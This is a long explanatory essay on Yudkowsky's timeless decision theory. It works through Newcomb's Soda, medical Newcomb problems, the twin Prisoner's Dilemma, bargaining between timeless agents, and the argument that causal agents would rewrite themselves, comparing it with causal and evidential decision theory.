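In Newcomb's Soda, another of Yudkowsky's problems, the agent has no tickle to notice. The subjects of a double-blind trial each drink one of two sodas, which a pseudo-random program assigns in equal numbers. One soda produces a strong but entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other produces the same kind of desire for vanilla. Each subject then picks one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

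| | Value of chocolate ice cream | Value of vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 |
| CDT and TDT | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 |

TDT sides with CDT because no arrow leads from the agent's computation to the program that assigns the sodas.

The sums of money match those in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky uses this to argue against a proposal Nozick made in 1993. Nozick suggested that people weigh evidential and causal reasons together, and take one box because the evidential stake, a million dollars, is so much larger. If so, the same people should eat chocolate. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box and settled on vanilla, though one of them said chocolate first. He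 admits that the sample is small. It shows that some people take one box and eat vanilla, which Nozick's proposal doesn't predict, but it can't show that these choices are rational.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues for chocolate on the grounds that people who choose it win more money. If the soda and the ice cream match with probability p, chocolate has the higher evidential value whenever p exceeds 0.5005, the same cutoff as for one-boxing. At p = 0.9, chocolate eaters are almost nine times richer on average. But these averages compare people who mostly drank different sodas. Among those who drank the chocolate soda, vanilla eaters got $1,001,000 and chocolate eaters $1,000,000. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a carrier of the gene who chews gum does worse than a non-carrier who abstains, and may wish for different genes, but has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding.

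The essay concedes that the case for chocolate depends on what the earlier subjects knew. If they knew of no link between the sodas and the ice creams, their choices are a poor guide for someone who has reasoned about the link, and vanilla is better. If they knew as much as the agent does and the correlation still held, the agent should expect to fit the pattern. A commenter replied that informed subjects who followed any fixed decision theory would choose independently of their soda, so there would be no correlation. The author answered that the soda might affect which decision theory a subject finds convincing.

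### Committing in advance

Gibbard and Harper wrote that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's, and Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain how the two differ. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) answer in *Functional Decision Theory* by offering a causal agent two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the prediction and binds the agent to take only box B. The second, for the version with the lesion, takes effect before any cancer spreads and binds the agent to give up smoking. The causal agent accepts the first because it will cause the predictor to fill the box, and rejects the second because it will not improve the agent's health.

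This proves that the problems differ even by the causal theorist's standards, but not that the difference matters to someone already standing in front of the boxes. A causal agent would reject the first commitment too if the offer came after the prediction. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the relevant difference is that the predictor models the agent and reasons about what it will do, and a lesion doesn't. In TDT's terms, an arrow runs from the agent's computation to the prediction, but none runs to the lesion, just as none runs to the father's identity in Nozick's case of the two possible fathers.

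The soda problem creates a matching difficulty for EDT. Before the trial, an evidential agent would rather commit to vanilla, which is worth $501,000 against $500,000 for chocolate, because the program has not yet assigned the soda and the commitment is no evidence about which one it will be. After drinking the soda, the same agent prefers chocolate, even though its payoff depends only on which soda it drank and which ice cream it eats, not on when it decided. Yudkowsky concludes that EDT is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent following it endorses different plans at different times without good reason.

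*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* replies that if the earlier subjects had all committed in advance too, and the 90% correlation had still held, an evidential agent would commit to chocolate and never change its mind. But then the early commitments would match sodas that a pseudo-random program assigned later, and that match would need an explanation. Perhaps the program's designer predicted the commitments. If so, an arrow runs from the agent's computation to the soda, and the problem is a version of Newcomb's.

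### Causes that shape the decision procedure

Much therefore depends on how a correlation comes about, and the stories often leave this out. In a game from the same essay, people with one gene live to 100 on average and people with another die at 40. Omega, a perfect predictor, announces that everyone who presses button A has the first gene and everyone who presses B has the second. The essay recommends A. A commenter distinguished three ways Omega could always be right. Omega might admit only players whose way of deciding already fits their genes, interfere with their answers, or alter their genes to match. The commenter thought only the last gives a player a reason to commit to A.

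Caspar Oesterheld built a similar uncertainty into the "Two-Boxing Gene" problem in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. A study finds that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene. Omega looks at the player's DNA instead of simulating the player, and fills box B only if the gene is absent. A timeless agent that uses the gum problem's graph takes both boxes. Wei Dai, writing about updateless decision theory, pointed out that if the people in the study decide in the same way as the player, the player's decision helps determine which genes the study links to one-boxing. The graph then needs a path from L, through the subjects' choices and the study's findings, to the contents of the box. If the dependence along this path is strong enough, one-boxing is the better choice.

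Johannes Treutlein wanted a case without this ambiguity. In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) he describes the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which Omega tells the player that it created them after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega put a million dollars in the opaque box and created a person who would take only that box. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and created a person who would take both. It may have done this by installing EDT or CDT, or by adding a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain. Treutlein argues that one-boxing wins, since everyone who does it finds the million. CDT and TDT take both boxes because nobody's decision can affect the coin, and he argues that this is a mistake.

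TDT's answer is less clear than that, because it depends on how one draws Omega's role. If the graph is modeled on the gum graph, the coin is a gating variable that selects one of two fixed computations, and setting an output doesn't affect the coin. Two-boxing is then worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. But to create a one-boxer, Omega has to know which programs take one box, so a second graph could add an arrow from L to Omega's choice of program, alongside the arrow from the coin. If an agent on this graph sets L to "one box" and then takes into account that Omega installed its program, it can infer that the coin landed heads. One-boxing is now worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Two commenters on Treutlein's post reached one-boxing in a similar way for updateless decision theory. One of them described the decision as choosing which world the agent will inhabit.

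The second result also depends on the order of the steps. If the agent conditions on its starting state before setting L, the coin keeps its probability of one half and two-boxing again has the higher expected payoff. The order matters here because Omega's choice of program depends on L. It made no difference for the pumps, where nothing in the controllers' starting states depended on L.

The same arrow could even appear in the gum problem. In Yudkowsky's story, the mutation that gives carriers the computation X spread because X makes them chew. If X's output had been "avoid gum", natural selection would not have favoured X among carriers, and running X would be weaker evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky's graph has no variable for this history, and the rule for choosing can't add one, so whether the rule recommends chewing depends partly on his decision to leave the variable out.

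Treutlein gives a second version, in which Omega creates the player as before but then simulates the player's decision and fills the box accordingly. He expects updateless decision theory to take one box here, and finds it odd that the answer should change when the correlation between choice and payoff stays the same. That oddity alone is no objection to a theory based on causal graphs. Seeing a wet sidewalk also calls for a different conclusion about rain than wetting it with a bucket does, however often rain and wet sidewalks have occurred together. But the second version does show how much TDT's answer can depend on a step that changes nobody's winnings.

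In the most direct reply to Treutlein, a commenter imagined three gurus, each teaching orphans a different decision theory. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one of each kind. Whatever the guru teaches, the heads child takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and the tails child takes both and gets $1,000. Each guru's pupils average $500,500, so EDT earns them nothing extra. Treutlein answered that Omega could have arranged for the children to be convinced only by a theory that fits their coin flip. This preserves the correlation, but it also means no teacher can increase a child's winnings by arguing for EDT.

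Another commenter objected that the decision is redundant, since the coin has already settled both the act and the money. Treutlein's post had already addressed this kind of objection by arguing that physics settles everyone's choices in advance, both here and in Newcomb's problem, and that knowing this doesn't help anyone decide. But he conceded that the answer depends on whose money the agent cares about. If a quantum coin produced equal numbers of heads worlds and tails worlds, an agent that cared equally about its counterparts in all of them would have no reason to prefer one box to two, because half of them would get the million whatever it did.

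## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

In the twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a timeless agent treats the two copies' acts like the displays of the two calculators, as results of one computation. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the twin's payoff in parentheses:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (3) | 0 (5) |
| Defect | 5 (0) | 1 (1) |

### One node and two acts

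The graph has a logical node L for the output of the copies' shared decision computation, an act for each copy, and a payoff for each copy:

act 1 ← L
act 2 ← L
payoff 1 ← f(act 1, act 2)
payoff 2 ← f(act 2, act 1)

The function f gives the payoff from the table. Altair leaves the payoffs out of his own graph because the two acts already determine them.

If the agent sets L to "cooperate", both copies cooperate and it gets 3. If it sets L to "defect", both defect and it gets 1. A timeless agent therefore cooperates. It ignores the payoffs of 5 and 0 because no value of L leads to them.

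As with the earlier payoffs, a causal agent defects whatever it believes about its twin. Its expected payoff is now 1 + c higher from defecting than from cooperating, where c is the probability the agent assigns to the twin cooperating, so the advantage is largest when the agent is certain that the twin will cooperate. Two causal copies both defect and get 1 each.

The timeless agent considers only its own payoff, so it doesn't cooperate out of concern for its twin. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suggested altruism as another way to get cooperation, in a game with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Suppose a player adds 0.3 times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 6.5 and defecting 6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.3, so cooperation dominates. But unlike a timeless agent, this player would cooperate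 even with someone it knew was going to defect.

The logical node matters more here than in Newcomb's problem, where a physical variable for the agent's decision rule can replace it because the Predictor examines that rule. Neither twin examines the other. One could perhaps set the state of the original agent before copying instead, but two agents that arrived at the same procedure independently, as the Mayan and Chinese calculators did, have no such common origin.

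### An opponent who may be different

Most opponents aren't exact copies of the agent, and the agent may not know how they decide. For this case, Altair draws arrows to the opponent's act from the agent's own computation and from a node for each other procedure the opponent might be using. He then merges those other nodes into one, "Not TDT". His general formula for expected utility doesn't simplify further, but he observes that defection no longer dominates and that whether to cooperate depends on the probabilities.

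Two probabilities are enough to get a definite answer. Let p be the chance that the opponent's act comes from L, and let q be the chance that the opponent cooperates if it doesn't. Then

value of cooperating = 3p + 3(1 − p)q

value of defecting = p + (1 − p)(1 + 4q)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2p − (1 − p)(1 + q). The first term is the gain from cooperating with an opponent that shares the computation, 3 instead of 1. The second is the loss from cooperating with any other opponent, which is 1 if that opponent defects and 2 if it cooperates. Cooperation pays when the gain is larger, that is, when

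p > (1 + q)/(3 + q)

| Chance q that an unrelated opponent cooperates | Cooperate if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 50% |

The threshold rises with q because an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Suppose p = 0.4. If unrelated opponents cooperate 20% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.56 and defecting 1.48, so the agent cooperates. If they cooperate 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.64 and defecting 2.92, so it defects.

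These figures depend on the payoffs. With Altair's sample utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating gains 1 with a sharer and loses 1 against anyone else, so the threshold is one half for any value of q.

### Known defectors, causal agents and near-copies

When the agent knows what kind of opponent it faces, the same formulas give:

| Opponent | p | q | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
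| Exact copy | 1 | any | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows CDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A timeless agent cooperates only with the copy. A causal agent may be just as clever and have the same tastes and memories, but it defects whatever value L takes, so the timeless agent defects against it. Altair also points out that a timeless agent defects against an opponent it knows will always cooperate. The theory therefore gives no general reason to return cooperation in a game played only once.

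If the opponent is only similar to the agent, the better choice depends on how likely their acts are to match. Suppose the opponent's act matches the agent's output with probability m, whichever output that is. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting is worth 5(1 − m) + m = 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Altair considers it reasonable in many cases to think that an opponent is more likely than not to cooperate if the agent does. That is not enough with these payoffs, since at m = 0.7 cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2. His own condition for cooperation is stricter and requires the match to be nearly certain whether the agent cooperates or defects.

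The cause of the match also matters. Two cousins may choose alike 90% of the time because they share a temperament, but an agent playing against its cousin can't use 90% for m unless the cousin's act would still match if L had a different output. If the cousin's act depends on the temperament and not on L, the cousin is like the predictor who looks up a player's home town, and a timeless agent defects.

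### What counts as similar

Yudkowsky defines a computation as having all its inputs fixed, so two agents with slightly different memories carry out different computations. Taken strictly, this definition would restrict the result to perfect copies. He relaxes it by allowing differences that don't affect the decision, such as the colour of a wall, but identifying those differences requires knowing a good deal about how the agent decides.

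Two agents that both follow TDT can still choose differently, because the algorithm's output depends on the beliefs it starts from. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent shares its computation, and the other puts the chance at 30%. By the threshold above, the first cooperates and the second defects, although both follow the theory correctly. Altair therefore skips a step when he writes that a timeless agent that knows its opponent also follows TDT can be certain that the opponent will cooperate if it does. The inference needs a further premise, for example that each agent knows the other's beliefs and that those beliefs match its own in every way that bears on the choice.

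Gary Drescher saw the gap as soon as Yudkowsky published the outline. He worried that the graph assumes the answer it is supposed to justify, and he wrote in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that this concern becomes more serious when the agents are only approximately alike. He compared the theory to the philosopher John Leslie's 1991 proposal that one should choose as though also choosing for other agents with a similar causal structure. Drescher had criticised that proposal, and he suspected TDT was a formal version of it.

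Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs which can read each other's source code can cooperate by the rule "cooperate if and only if my opponent's code is the same as mine", a result Altair cites as being in the spirit of TDT. This test for similarity is exact but far too narrow, since changing a single character would end the cooperation even if the change made no difference to what the program does. Later programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, which handles some dependence between different computations. But they also cooperate with opponents that always cooperate, so Altair doesn't count them as true instances of TDT.

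In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty about groups. Suppose agents meet at random in a large population where 80% share one computation and the other 20% share another. The large group should cooperate, because each member then earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average even if the small group defects, compared with 1 if everyone defects. For a member of the small group, p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, which is well below the threshold, so it defects and earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average.

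Belonging to a small group is therefore an advantage, but Yudkowsky doubted that an agent could exploit this deliberately. If five groups of 20% each reason that they are small enough to defect, everybody gets 1. But all five have followed the same reasoning, so perhaps they were really one large group and should have cooperated for 3 each. An agent can't escape a large group by basing its choice on random noise either, because the other members have the same motive to try it. The theory doesn't specify how alike two pieces of reasoning must be to count as one, and in this example whether everyone gets 1 or 3 depends on the answer.

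### Superrationality

In the longer of his two abstracts, Yudkowsky says that TDT formalises "superrationality", an idea the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. Roughly, equally rational players facing the same choice should expect to reach the same answer. Each should therefore pick the answer that is best if everybody gives it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate.

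For exact copies, the two arguments both favor cooperation, because mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1. TDT adds a reason for comparing only those two outcomes, since both acts descend from one node. It also replaces the assumption that all rational players think alike with a probability that the opponent does, and gives an answer even when that probability is small. A player who relied on the assumption would cooperate with a clever causal agent, which would defect and leave the player with nothing.

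TDT can also recommend cooperation without any symmetry between the players. Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen for another purpose, but it illustrates the point. Here are its payoffs, with the moves renamed and Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays fair | Column is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Row is open | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is guarded | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets one more by being greedy than by being fair. Suppose Column chooses without seeing Row's move, and Row can reliably forecast Column's decision. The causal graph then has an arrow from Column's computation to Row's forecast. If Column's computation outputs "fair", Row does best to be open, and Column gets 3. If it outputs "greedy", Row does best to be guarded, and Column gets 2. Column therefore plays fair if it follows timeless decision theory, even though the two players have different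 options and payoffs and need not think alike. If Row has no insight into Column, the graph lacks this arrow, and Column does better by being greedy.

Yudkowsky doesn't work any of this out in the chapters where he presents the timeless graphs and the rule for choosing, which use Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem as examples. The twin result follows easily from his rule, as the calculation with L shows, but the reader has to supply the graph. The result isn't in the body of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* either, where his list of omitted topics includes the claim that rational agents can cooperate. Wei Dai gives a short expected-payoff calculation in the comments, and Altair's paper has the general formula. The abstract's claim holds for exact copies. For other agents, it depends on the values of p and q, which are the "certain circumstances" mentioned in the longer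 abstract.

### When timeless agents have to bargain

Dai's calculation was part of an objection. In his game, Omega has two timeless agents and asks the player to submit a third agent of any kind. Two of the three then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 6 and the cooperator scores 0. Omega's agents know the submitted agent's code but not which opponent they are facing.

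Suppose the player submits a causal agent. Each of Omega's agents is equally likely to face the other timeless agent or the causal one. Cooperating is worth 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so Omega's agents cooperate. The causal agent defects and gets 6. A timeless agent in its place would have cooperated and received 5. The player therefore does better by submitting the causal agent, even if the player follows TDT.

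Yudkowsky answered that this was like sometimes having to play against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard may score higher than the agents it beats, but that doesn't make it more rational. He also saw that this reply was incomplete, because a player had chosen the cardboard expecting the timeless agents to tolerate it. They might do better to defect whenever the third agent is a causal one, so that no player has a reason to submit one. They would each lose 1.5 on average by carrying out that policy, and it deters the player only if the player foresees it before choosing. Whether the player adapts to their policy or they adapt to the player's submission depends on who "acts first", which Yudkowsky called an open problem.

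Agents that can work out each other's decisions may respond to moves that nobody has made yet, so the order of moves in time doesn't determine which agent in effect moves first. One participant in the discussion proposed an order based on the power to simulate. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B in effect moves first, and A has to take B's decision as given. Oddly, this favours the simpler agent in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver too simple to predict anything can commit to driving straight, and the cleverer driver, who foresees this, has to swerve. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the better predictor wins. Yudkowsky found it unacceptable that more computing power should ever harm a rational agent, but he had no rule that prevented it.

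Even identical agents have difficulty when the best outcome requires them to act differently. The two pumps at the drainage station would drain 4 units an hour if one ran fast and the other slow, but their shared program can only give both the same instruction, so they drain at most 2. If each controller had its own source of random numbers, the program could tell each pump to run fast with probability 1/3. The power would fail one time in nine, but the average would rise to about 2.7 units an hour. Yudkowsky mentioned randomised choices as a possible answer to the question of who moves first, and said he had not yet done anything with the idea.

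In 2009 he also published a list of problems he couldn't solve for TDT. One was how an agent should act when its opponent responds both to its decision and to how that decision depends on the opponent's, as in Dai's game. Another was how several timeless agents should divide a prize.

Dividing $300 among three agents by majority vote shows why this is hard. They might agree on $100 each, but two could vote for $150 each and leave the third with nothing. The third could then offer one of those two $200 and keep $100. The agent left with nothing can make a better offer in turn, and this can continue indefinitely, because some majority can always improve on any division. If the three were exact copies in identical positions, they could set their common output to "equal shares". But once two have formed a coalition, the insiders and the outsider have different information and different things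 to gain. They no longer carry out the same computation, so a single node can't represent all three decisions.

A timeless agent must also decide which of the other side's conditional plans to respond to. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that an agent should accept an offer to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits both sides, but should refuse to pay someone who has committed to destroying the universe unless they receive a ransom. Giving in to threats encourages others to make them. But in both cases the other side commits to doing one thing if the agent agrees and another if it doesn't, and the rule for setting L doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer. If the ransomer's commitment is fixed in the agent's graph, an agent following the rule will pay.

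## The argument that other agents would choose to become timeless agents

A causal decision theorist can follow every calculation with the node L and still deny that anyone should choose by setting it. Yudkowsky wrote much of the first half of his 2010 paper for this reader. Before drawing any graphs, he asks what kind of agent CDT and EDT would recommend becoming, by their own formulas. In outline, he argues as follows:

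1. If an agent's goals stay the same, it should not want to bind its later self.
2. Causal and evidential agents do want this in some problems.
3. If they could rewrite their own decision procedures, they would therefore do so.
4. In a large class of problems, they would rewrite themselves to make whichever decision pays best for an agent that makes it.
5. Problems in this class are fair tests of rationality.
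6. The rational decision in these problems is therefore the one the rewritten agent makes.

TDT comes in only afterwards, as a way of reaching the same decisions without any rewriting.

### Plans, commitments and rewritten programs

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it will still favour its current choice for tomorrow when tomorrow comes, provided that its goals don't change and it learns nothing that its plan left out. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 comes, is dynamically inconsistent. They might even pay for a contract that rules out the early payment. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would leave its own decision procedure unchanged when able to rewrite it.

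A CDT agent lacks both properties in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor will scan the agent at 7 a.m. and the agent will choose at 8. At 6 a.m. the agent considers rewriting itself so that it will take only box B. The scan would then reveal a one-boxer, and the Predictor would fill the box. The rewrite would lead to the money through an ordinary causal chain, so the agent values the rewrite at $1,000,000 and staying the same at $1,000. It would pay up to $999,000 for the rewrite. If it cannot rewrite itself, it takes both boxes at 8 a.m.

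An EDT agent already takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it has no reason to rewrite itself for that problem. But it is inconsistent in Newcomb's Soda, where it would commit to vanilla before the trial and then choose chocolate after drinking the soda.

Yudkowsky also appeals to *invariance*, the principle that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. CDT would violate this principle if programming oneself at 6 a.m. to take one box were the same choice as deciding at 8 a.m. to take it. A causal theorist will deny that they are the same, because only the earlier choice can influence the scan.

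An agent can want to bind itself even when there is no predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A CDT agent thinks today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones, so it skips today and does the same each day after. It would gain a great deal from a contract that forced it to go.

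### Paying not to know

In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a CDT agent would pay to stay ignorant. The Predictor usually makes its forecast first, but in 10% of games it waits, sees which boxes the player has chosen, and only then decides whether to put the million in box B. The player doesn't know which kind of game this is. Let q be the probability that box B is already full in a game where the Predictor has moved first. Then a CDT agent calculates:

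value of one-boxing = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000q = $100,000 + $900,000q

value of two-boxing = 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × ($1,000,000q + $1,000) = $1,000 + $900,000q

One-boxing is better by $99,000 whatever q is, so the agent takes only box B. The Predictor foresees this, and the agent gets the million in both kinds of game. Now suppose the agent will learn the order of moves before it chooses:

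| | Share of games | Agent knows the order | Agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor moves first | 90% | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes B, gets $1,000,000 |
| Predictor moves second | 10% | Takes B, gets $1,000,000 | Takes B, gets $1,000,000 |
| Average | | $100,900 | $1,000,000 |

Before the game, the CDT agent would pay up to $899,100 to avoid learning the order of moves. Free information normally can't harm an agent, because the agent can ignore it. But a CDT agent can't ignore this information, because once it knows that the Predictor has already moved, it takes both boxes. A timeless agent takes only box B whatever the order, so it has no reason to pay to learn the order or to avoid learning it.

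The CDT agent's attitude toward learning who moved first also reverses during the game. After the time for a forecast has passed, an agent that expects to stay ignorant will think that box B is full if the Predictor moved first. Knowing the order would then let it take an extra $1,000 in 90% of games, so it would pay up to $900 to find out. A Predictor that foresees this purchase leaves the box empty, and the agent's expected payoff falls back to $100,900, minus whatever it paid.

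A causal theorist can answer that information often harms people when others know they have it. Robbers have less reason to threaten a shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe. It can be sensible to avoid such knowledge, so paying to stay ignorant doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. But the knowledge is dangerous only because of what the person would do with it. An agent that could be relied on to take one box wouldn't need to avoid learning the order, and a CDT agent would rewrite itself into such an agent if it could.

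### Gloria

Yudkowsky distinguishes two classes of problem to describe what the rewritten agent would be like. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent physically does, as when someone buys a drink from a machine. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff may also depend on which decision someone predicts the agent will make, but on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because taking box B can yield a million dollars or nothing, depending on the prediction.

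Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria, who always makes the decision d with the highest V(d), the expected payoff of being an agent that decides d. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor, V("only B") is $1,000,000 and V("both") is $1,000, so she takes one box. In an action-determined problem, V(d) is the expected payoff of the act, so she does the same as a CDT agent.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before anyone predicts its behaviour has a reason to decide as Gloria does. If it rewrites itself to decide d, the rewrite causes both the act d and, as far as the predictor is reliable, the prediction of d. The causal expected utility of the rewrite is therefore V(d). An agent following its own formula will choose the rewrite with the highest V(d), which leads to the same decision as Gloria's.

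This reasoning requires that the payoff depend on nothing else about the agent. If the Predictor fined people for rewriting themselves, V(d) wouldn't include the fine. The reasoning also requires that the agent rewrite itself before the prediction.

### Predictions made before the rewrite

If a CDT agent first gets the chance to rewrite itself at 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the scan, its calculation changes:

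| Time of the rewrite | Value of becoming a one-boxer | Value of remaining a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m., before the scan | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 7:30 a.m., after the scan | $1,000,000 · q | $1,000,000 · q + $1,000 |

Rewriting itself at 7:30 would cost the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, because the rewrite can't influence a scan that has already happened. Even if the Predictor foresaw at 7 a.m. whether the agent would rewrite itself, CDT would still treat the forecast as settled. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 6 a.m. for all future problems therefore becomes an agent that takes one box if the rewrite influenced the prediction and both boxes if the Predictor relied on an earlier scan, which makes it different from Gloria.

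The twin dilemma has the same limit. Suppose two CDT copies are already in separate rooms, and each can rewrite itself before choosing. Two Glorias would both cooperate and get 3 each. But neither CDT copy's rewrite can affect the other copy, so neither has a causal reason to become a cooperator, and both defect and get 1. If the agent rewrote itself before someone copied it, the rewrite would affect both players, and the agent would have a causal reason to become one that cooperates with its copies.

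Yudkowsky therefore has a good argument that causal agents would imitate Gloria when they can influence the predictions, but not that they would adopt her way of deciding in general. He can still object that a rational procedure shouldn't contain an arbitrary date. It seems odd to treat two equally accurate forecasts differently because one used a scan from 5:59 and the other used one from 6:01. But for a causal theorist the date isn't arbitrary, because it separates the forecasts the agent could influence from those it couldn't.

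### Rachel's envy

Even if other agents would choose to become fully timeless, that wouldn't prove that one-boxing is rational. Gibbard and Harper (1978) concluded in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being irrational, irrationality will be profitable. It can then be rational to make oneself irrational, just as it can be rational to take a pill that clouds one's judgment for enough money.

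The philosopher David Lewis gave a related answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, which takes its title from the one-boxers' taunt. He replied for two-boxers that they have no choice about the million, because it is either already in the box or not, and that they choose only whether to take the other thousand.

In his 1999 book, James Joyce imagines two players, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Irene, who is rich, asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel admits that she does, but says she envies Irene's options, not her choice. Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel thinks Irene should have taken the extra $1,000 too. Joyce allows that Rachel might have had a reason to become more like Irene before the forecast, if she thought this could affect it.

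Yudkowsky answers that Irene got her options only because she was someone who would choose as she did. The Predictor didn't consider her family or her theory of rationality, and it would have filled the box for Rachel too if she were going to refuse the $1,000. If someone envies the options that come with a choice, and is free to make that choice, Yudkowsky sees no reason why she shouldn't.

Rachel can object that she can no longer become the type of person who gets a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if determinism prevents an agent from controlling what type of decider it is, then determinism also prevents a deterministic CDT agent from controlling its individual acts. This is a fair reply to an objection about determinism, but Rachel's objection, like Nozick's, is about influence.

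Schwarz accepts that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he points out that a binding commitment turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. On his account, making the commitment is a rational causal decision, but carrying it out involves no further decision, so it can't count against CDT. A participant in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* quoted another view, that two-boxing is the rational act but rational agents will usually take one box because they have rationally adopted a disposition to do so. The participant thought the remaining dispute was only about words.

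The dispute is substantive for someone who reaches the boxes without having adopted any disposition. Yudkowsky's advice to that person depends on the premise that rational agents shouldn't need to bind themselves. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* rejects a closely related principle, that an agent's successive acts should add up to the plan it considers best. It argues that an agent controls only its present choice, so what would happen if it chose differently at other times is irrelevant to what it should do now. On this view, the principle should be expected to fail when an agent's preferences differ from one choice to the next, much as two players' preferences do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The essay acknowledges as a puzzle that CDT violates the principle even in a case called Newcomb Insurance, which appears to meet the restricted conditions under which one might have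 expected the principle to hold.

The self-modification argument therefore does not prove that CDT refutes itself. It is still a problem for anyone who thinks that a theory of rational choice should recommend following itself. A causal theorist who doesn't think so can recommend self-modification at 6 a.m. and taking both boxes at 8 a.m. without contradiction.

### Which games are fair?

Gibbard and Harper's complaint is plainly right about some games. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, only agents who choose by alphabetical order get the reward. Someone who picks the same option for another reason gets nothing. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined Omega examining people's source code, giving $1 million to those who don't subscribe to TDT, and making those who do watch the *Alien* films from the third one on. Neither game is decision-determined, because the payoff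 depends on how the agent decides and not just on what it decides. Newcomb's Problem is different because the Predictor pays anyone it expects to take only box B, including someone who does so out of superstition.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a theory's success in one odd game shouldn't impress anyone if it does badly elsewhere. Choosing alphabetically fails in most problems, and they think EDT's answer to the smoking lesion is independent evidence against EDT. They argue that if a new theory one-boxes and smokes, it begs the question to object that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

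Two problems from 2012 test whether Yudkowsky's definition of fairness is good enough. In one, Omega tells the player that it has already simulated an agent running TDT on this problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Box A holds the usual $1,000. Omega bases the contents of box B on the TDT simulation no matter who is playing.

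A timeless player shares its computation with the simulated agent, so it expects $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, and it takes one. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so the million is there. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A held just under $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the CDT player would get almost twice as much as the timeless player.

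In the other problem, there are ten boxes, and the player may take one. Omega has simulated a timeless agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A timeless agent takes its least likely box at most 10% of the time, so its best policy is to pick each box with equal probability, which wins $100,000 on average. Omega then finds a ten-way tie and puts the money in box 1. Any other kind of agent can work this out and take the million. With more boxes, the timeless agent does even worse.

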